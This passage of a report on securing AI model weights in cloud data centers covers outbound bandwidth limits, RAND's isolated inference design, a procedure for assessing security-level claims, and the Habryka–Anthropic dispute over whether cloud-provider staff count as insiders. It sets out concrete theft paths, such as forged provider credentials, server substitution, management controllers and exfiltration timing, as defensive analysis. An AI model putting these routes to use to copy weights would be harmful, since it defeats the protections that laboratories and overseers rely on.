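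| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Answers that fit through in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 270 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 27 million |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 2.7 million |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 2.5 years | 270,000 |

A limit of 1 megabit per second is more than enough for a research company's own staff. A consumer service with hundreds of millions of daily answers would need something closer to 100 megabits per second, and a thief could then copy out the weights in less than a day. Images and video would need far more. The company could spread the service over ten enclaves with lower limits, but a thief who controlled all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each.

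The times in the table also assume that the thief wants an exact copy. A somewhat less accurate copy, with 4 bits per parameter instead of 8, would take half as long, about 46 days at 1 megabit per second. But a thief who used the whole connection would crowd out every legitimate answer, and people would notice. Using only a tenth of the connection to hide the theft would stretch the 93 days for an exact copy to two and a half years.

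A hardware limit on outbound traffic works even if nobody detects the theft, and an intruder on a machine inside can't switch it off. Thiergart and colleagues note that it depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest keeping the outbound traffic small by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by sending out a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside write the code.

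The limit does not protect small secrets. In *Security*, a talk about data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a valuable research idea may be a few lines of code. A 1-megabit-per-second connection can send a 100-kilobyte file in less than a second. The model's answers are valuable too, because someone could train a competing model on them.

A tenant in an ordinary cloud can't get the same protection by limiting traffic from its model servers, because copying a disk bypasses the servers' network connections. The draft therefore combines the traffic limit with an isolated network and a building that the company controls.

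### RAND's design for running a finished model

Thiergart ended her 2025 talk with a list of open problems, including whether a company could still serve a model at security level 5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that it could, for some purposes. The proposal covers inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

RAND's design divides the data center into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes. A data diode physically lets data through in only one direction, for example over a fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A thief who takes over a machine behind an inbound diode can receive instructions but can't send the weights back the same way. A model that answers questions also needs an outbound path for its answers, and that path should be small, simple and carefully checked.

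RAND wants the rules that govern exchanges between the parts to be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Such proofs become much harder as systems grow, so the design includes only the features the job needs, down to the circuits. The software also stays fixed, because every change would mean repeating some of the proof.

RAND says that these facilities can be built today with proven technology. This seems to conflict with its 2024 judgment that security level 5 was not yet possible, and with the view of Thiergart and colleagues that today's accelerators lack protections that will take years to develop. The positions may be compatible, because a center that only runs finished models with fixed software gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than one where researchers train new models every day. RAND also recommends starting detailed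 design and prototyping, so its claim still has to be tested in a real building.

Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It suits a government agency that needs one reliable model for a year much better than a company that sells a public chatbot and changes the model every few weeks.

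### What isolation would cost an AI company

Research would slow down first. Engineers couldn't open a programming session next to the weights, and even a small fix would need testing and signing. Training across several sites may become impossible, because enclaves can't connect directly to each other. Anything larger than the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which sites train separately and exchange their updates by courier once a day. Large training runs normally combine updates far more often than that, so nobody knows how good the resulting model would be.

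Software updates arrive late in any isolated network because someone has to screen them and carry them in. The delay is less dangerous than it would be on the internet, since an attacker has to get inside before using a known flaw, but an insider or an intruder who arrived with an earlier delivery could still exploit one. Outside training data also has to be screened. The draft requires the company to hold all of it in a separate staging area until it passes a check for content designed to corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that no current method is reliable against a skilled attacker.

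The demands on staff may be the largest obstacle. Protected areas must have at least two authorized people present at all times, visiting repair technicians need a continuous escort, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that frontier engineers don't want to move to a data center in the desert, that US security clearances take too long for the industry, and that many key technical staff aren't US citizens. She also thought that strictly separating teams would reduce productivity too much. According to RAND, protecting research ideas from the most capable states could also require limits on remote work, travel and communication.

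These objections explain why no company should expect to move into such a network on short notice. The draft concentrates on measures that need years of preparation, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features, so that companies can switch to security level 5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says AI will probably start to automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. The institute hosts the group that wrote the draft, so it has an interest in urgency, but the long construction times are hard to dispute.

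### Match the region to the attacker

| Attacker | Shared region | Sovereign region of the same provider | Air-gapped site that the company runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen customer credentials | The company's own rules decide | Same | The thief must also get inside the network |
| Intruder in the control plane | Can reach the weights from the provider's worldwide systems | Must break into the region's own systems or get malicious code into an update | Must take over the company's own management systems |
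| The provider itself | Can change the host software | Can change it if local staff install the update, and the parent company still receives legal orders | Has no access, but the company's staff, suppliers and government do |

A company that worries mainly about leaked passwords and careless sharing has little reason to leave a shared region, because a sovereign region would give it fewer tools to prevent them. Moving makes the most sense for a company that takes the theft of a provider's signing key seriously and can accept the accelerators available in the sovereign region. A sovereign region from the same provider only partly protects against the government of the provider's home country. A company that fears that government also has to keep its keys elsewhere or keep the weights off that provider's machines.

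The company can choose a different region for each copy of its weights. It could train in a shared region with the best accelerators, serve European customers a smaller model from the sovereign region, and store the backup of its most capable model offline. A set of weights is only as well protected as the least secure place that holds a copy, so the company should keep its most capable model in as few places as possible.

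Moving the weights also leaves the old copies behind, where the worldwide control plane can still reach them. The company should use its original inventory to find and delete every copy, then destroy the keys that encrypted them. Destroying the keys matters because the company can't confirm that the provider has erased every disk. Neither step will help if anyone copied the weights before the move.

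## Judge whether a hosted workload meets a stated security level

A laboratory may claim that its weights meet RAND's security level 3 (SL3), which covers criminal syndicates and insiders, while other companies own the data centers that hold the weights. A regulator, a customer, an auditor or the laboratory's own security team then has to judge the claim based on how far each attacker could get into the provider's systems, as well as the attacker's money and skill, which RAND's levels grade.

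### An assessor's procedure

1. Write the claim so that someone could prove it false. "Our weights meet SL3" is too loose. A better version gives the date, the model, every region and cloud that holds a copy, and the attackers who supposedly can't copy it.
2. List the attackers in scope and out of scope, by the access they could gain as well as by their resources. An SL2 claim has to cover at least a thief with stolen customer credentials. An SL3 claim should add a dishonest administrator at the laboratory and someone who finds a cross-tenant flaw. An SL4 claim has to include an intruder with the provider's signing key, because a state-backed group has already obtained one. Treat the provider's technicians, its executives and its government separately, and write "in" or "out" beside each.
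3. Draw every path from each attacker's starting point to readable weights. Start with the inventory of management calls, then add the paths that no permission in the tenant's account governs, such as the host software.
4. Beside each control on a path, write down who can switch it off. Credit the control against an attacker only if that attacker can't. If one administrator can remove two controls, count them as one.
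5. Credit an alarm only if somebody could act on it before the copy finishes. A copy inside the provider's network can finish before the call even appears in the log.
6. Judge each attacker by the weakest path. Nine guarded paths don't make up for an open one.
7. Write down what the laboratory still has to trust, with the evidence for each item.

Under step 4, an organization policy that an intruder can detach in a few minutes shouldn't count as prevention, which will seem harsh to a team that has spent months on its policies. The assessor can record the policy as a delay, because the intruder may make a mistake or leave a trace while detaching it.

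### A terabyte of weights in a shared region

Suppose a laboratory serves its model from an ordinary AWS region. It has removed the in-guest agents and written organization policies. It stores the weights only on encrypted disks. An external key manager in the laboratory's own building controls decryption and refuses requests beyond the number of servers the laboratory has scheduled. The laboratory doesn't use attestation, because AWS's measurements covered only the firmware when Eisoldt and colleagues examined them.

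| Control | Stolen customer credentials | Intruder in the control plane | The provider itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with hardware keys | Counts against a stolen password, but not a stolen token | No, a forger skips sign-in | No |
| Narrow permissions | Counts, unless the thief has an administrator's credentials | No, the intruder poses as someone with more | No |
| Organization policies | Counts, unless the thief reaches the management account | No, the intruder can detach them | No |
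| No agents in the machines | Counts, unless the thief can change images or startup scripts | Partly, the intruder has to restart a machine or attack the host | No |
| Limits on the servers' outbound traffic | Counts against uploads from a server | No, the intruder can change the limits | No |
| External key manager | Counts against unscheduled requests | Partly, it protects stored disks but not memory | Partly, for the same reason |
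| Logs copied outside the cloud | Evidence after the theft | Evidence only of what AWS logged | Very little |
| AWS's barriers against its own operators | Not relevant | Partly, but the laboratory can't test them | No, AWS can replace them |

The laboratory is well protected against a thief with one engineer's credentials, because several controls would have to fail and different people have the power to switch them off. It is most exposed to a flaw in the program that serves the model. A thief who used such a flaw to run commands would have access to the weights in the program's memory and to a connection that must stay open to send the model's answers.

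No control gets full credit against an intruder in the control plane, who could still take a scheduled server's place or read a running server's memory. AWS's internal partitioning might stop either attack, but the laboratory would have to trust AWS on that. Moving to a provider whose attestation covers the operating system would earn more credit in this column than any change to the permissions.

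The laboratory's written judgment might read:

> As of 1 December 2026, an outsider with one engineer's credentials should not be able to copy readable weights from this region. An intruder who can forge the provider's credentials might be able to copy them by taking the place of a scheduled server, and the provider could copy them by changing its host software. We rely on the provider's word that nobody has stolen its signing keys, on a consultancy's review of its server design, and on the four people who can sign in to our management account.

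That supports an SL2 claim and rules out an SL4 claim. SL3 is harder to judge because it depends on whether "insiders" include the people who work for the provider.

### The same weights in an air-gapped region

The provider may build an air-gapped region for a government customer and run it with vetted local staff. If the laboratory moves the same disks and servers there, it also has to move its key manager inside.

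| Control | Stolen customer credentials | Intruder in the control plane | The provider itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Counts, the thief has to get inside or recruit someone | Counts against an intruder in the public cloud, but not one already inside | No, its staff work there |
| Separate signing keys and identity system | No, a stolen local credential is genuine | Counts against keys stolen elsewhere | No, its staff run both |
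| Narrow outbound link that the customer controls | Counts | Counts | Counts against network transfers, but not against a drive in a pocket |
| Screening of incoming software | Not relevant | Partly, it may catch a malicious update | Partly, if the customer does the screening |
| Permissions and organization policies | Count, with the same exceptions | No, once the intruder is inside | No |
| No agents in the machines | Counts, with the same exceptions | Partly, as before | No |
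| Key manager that the laboratory runs | Counts against unscheduled requests | Partly, as before | Partly, if the provider's staff can't reach the device |
| Logs on the laboratory's own system | Evidence, possibly in time to search people who leave | Same, if the region's software recorded the theft | Very little |

The air gap helps most against an intruder in the control plane, because Storm-0558 couldn't have presented a forged token to a region it couldn't reach. The air gap makes an SL4 claim plausible, provided someone screens updates well and searches people for storage drives.

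If the government customer guards the facility and runs the outbound link, the provider's staff can read the weights but will struggle to remove them. If the provider does both, the air gap adds almost no protection against the provider.

### The dispute over Anthropic's weights

In November 2025, a public argument broke out over step 2 of the procedure. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then at version 2.2, ties the AI company's safeguards to what its models can do. In it, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights of models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The attackers in scope included organized criminals, "corporate espionage teams" and Anthropic's own employees. The policy left out others, including "sophisticated insiders" (defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the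 weights) and state programs aimed specifically at Anthropic.

That last exclusion was added on 14 May 2025, in what Anthropic (2026) calls a minor revision to a footnote. The previous version of the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its cloud providers. His argument went like this:

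1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have a corporate espionage team, and Anthropic had promised to withstand such teams.
2. Customers could use Anthropic's models in many of these companies' regions, so copies of the weights were probably in ordinary data centers there.
3. With a senior executive's backing, a team could alter the entry logs, or divert the setup of a new server to a machine of its choice. It would then have almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights.
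4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably in breach of its own policy.

Diverting a server's setup is an attack through the control plane, and the laboratory in the example has no control that would reliably prevent it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including the clouds. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant even a team with executive backing would fail. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

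Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the attack was out of scope for the same reason. He found it natural to count people at a provider as insiders, and cited a definition on CISA's website. At current capability levels, he worried most about terrorists working alone or in small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people with authorized access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the providers had it. This weakened his original answer, because a data center executive who could get to the machines but had no permission to handle the weights would not be a sophisticated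 insider, and the promise to withstand espionage teams would still apply. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but said he wasn't confident.

Habryka's reading fits the text better because Anthropic's own list of attackers contained the phrase "internal employees". Whether the weights were exposed is a separate question, and neither side published evidence that could settle it. AWS's claim that its operators have no way into customers' machines is a good answer to the idea that an executive could simply log in, but a weaker answer to physical attacks, some of which need only cheap equipment.

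The safeguards Anthropic outlined in October 2024 show how Clinton and Habryka could both have been right. They included approval by several people for access to weights, temporary permissions, audits of the company's cloud settings, and fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic could apply all of these in every cloud, as Clinton said, and a provider could still read a server's memory. The list was a non-binding plan, so Anthropic may have added stronger protections since.

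Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three providers had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Both figures are guesses with no stated method, and he called the scenario unlikely himself. One critic replied that the theft would be a felony and that the damage to the provider's market value would far outweigh the gain. Habryka agreed that it would be a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, but pointed out that Volkswagen had cheated anyway.

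An assessor doesn't have to settle the percentage. If a laboratory thinks its provider is very unlikely to steal from it, that justifies openly accepting the risk and marking the provider's executives "out of scope", but not crediting a control that doesn't exist. Habryka similarly suggested explicitly exempting compute providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version.

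### Cloud providers in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. That version's recommendations on weight theft don't mention cloud providers, so the ambiguity remains in a different form.

Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its standard now also requires a strong argument that stolen weights won't make individuals or "relatively small teams" much more dangerous. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it. It's unclear whether a provider's espionage team would count as a small team. The standard is also harder to fail than the old promise because it concerns catastrophic harm, and a rival that stole the weights to improve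 its own products might cause none.

For more capable models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, a standard it can't promise to meet alone. It adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If such a regime existed and covered Google, Microsoft and Amazon, it could remove them from the list of attackers. The self-policing agreement that Anthropic and other companies signed with President Trump hardly looks like such a regime. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for stronger requirements than the agreement's.

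Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research, even insiders with maximal access shouldn't be able to cause catastrophic harm with a model. These insiders include employees and contractors, up to the chief executive. A cloud provider is a kind of contractor, but Anthropic doesn't say whether a provider's staff count as insiders.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which would be a natural place to answer these questions. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers model weight security in an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of its models, in the discussion of measures that block harmful actions.

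At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the training of Anthropic's next model, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. An assessor would want to know who operates those clusters. If a cloud provider does, the restrictions may work well against outsiders but leave the 2025 dispute unresolved.

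Any laboratory's framework can have the same gap. An assessor should look for answers to these questions:

- Does the laboratory list its provider's technicians, executives and government as attackers, in scope or out?
- Does it define an insider by employment, by permission to handle the weights, or by access to the machines?
- Does its commitment cover every cloud and region that holds a copy, including those that other companies use to resell the model?
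- Who outside the laboratory has checked?

If a framework leaves the first two questions open, the assessor can't use it as evidence about the provider at all.

### NIST's draft for AI data centers

Assessors' work would be easier if they could hold providers to a common standard, but Guo and Tomlinson (2026) conclude in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that there are no established standards specifically for AI data centers. Their draft, NIST SP 800-239, is meant as groundwork for such a standard. It came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September.

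Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. The management zone configures servers, provisions storage and networks, manages identities and keeps audit records, so it resembles what cloud providers call the control plane.

They describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the building's systems from malicious code that either might run. They recommend that operators watch each tenant's access to data and models for signs of an attack, but this is in tension with their recommendation that confidential computing keep operators from seeing what they have no right to see. An assessor should therefore ask exactly what the provider's monitoring can observe on a machine that holds the weights, since a monitoring tool with enough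 access is another way to reach them.

The draft also describes a path of attack that a tenant's inventory would miss. Servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and can install firmware and control how the server starts. An intruder who reaches these controllers through the provider's management network could change a server underneath the laboratory's software, and the changes could survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

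Guo and Tomlinson's main recommendations for operators are continuous logging instead of occasional audits, hardware that checks firmware before it runs, confidential computing, and human approval for critical actions. They also want operators to build in "verification-by-design", giving users live results from security monitoring and compliance checks. These aims are sensible, but an assessor couldn't pass or fail a provider on them, because the draft sets no thresholds or tests. It also leaves the building's security, the supply chain and staff vetting to a companion project, though these are the routes an executive who sends a team into the data center would use.

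Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, users and model owners, but puts more emphasis on operators. The law firm thinks the final version may enter federal procurement rules, as earlier NIST publications have. The firm advises companies on such matters, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but federal contracts already require contractors to follow NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

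Other standards work helps less with hosted weights. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025), which concerns supercomputers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, analyzes data centers where a single owner trains frontier models for itself. It sets aside the problem faced by a laboratory that rents its machines.

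### Evidence a provider could show

Until a standard with tests exists, the assessor has to ask the provider for evidence directly. The requests below are for evidence a provider could produce, based on some of NIST's recommendations and the gaps in the example.

| Evidence | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A live record of every person or tool that accessed the servers running the laboratory's machines | Technicians aren't reading the weights | Access that the provider doesn't log, or may not disclose |
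| A list of who can command the management controllers, and a log of the commands | An intruder in one management service can't reach every server | Flaws in the controllers |
| Firmware and host software that the laboratory can rebuild and compare with a signed measurement | The server started with the code that the laboratory reviewed | Physical attacks, and flaws in that code |
| How often each signing key changes, how many tenants it covers, and a log of its use | A stolen key would have a limited reach, and somebody would notice | A theft by a route that nobody has thought of |
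| Two named people's approval of each host update, with an outside reviewer who can see the code | One employee can't add a back door | An order from the top of the company |
| Door records and camera footage for the rooms that hold the servers | Nobody opened a server | Whether the cameras cover the right servers |

Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had the last kind of evidence. He added that even a customer who got the footage could hardly confirm that the provider was telling the truth about where the servers were.

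A trial would be more convincing than most of these documents. The laboratory could start a server with dummy weights in memory, and the provider could give an outside team the same tools and access as its most senior operators. If the team failed to recover the weights in two weeks, the assessor would have good evidence that they are protected from technicians and from intruders who steal a technician's access. The result would be weak evidence of protection against attackers who can also rewrite the host software, unless the provider lets the testers try that too. Providers will hesitate because the test is expensive and a successful theft would be embarrassing, but a laboratory that spends billions on computing has some leverage to insist.

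The assessor should judge evidence by the same rule as controls, and rely on it for a given attacker only if that attacker couldn't have fabricated it. A provider's own access log is good evidence about a technician who can't edit it, but almost no evidence about the provider's executives. For executives, the assessor needs evidence from someone the executives don't control, such as the chip maker's signature on an attestation report or an inspector who is paid by the laboratory and can visit without notice.

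Each item should also have an expiry date. A new region, a new type of machine or a change in the provider's host software can open a path that wasn't there during the assessment, so the contract should require the provider to announce such changes in advance. If the provider won't agree to that, the assessor should date the judgment and not claim that it holds after that date.
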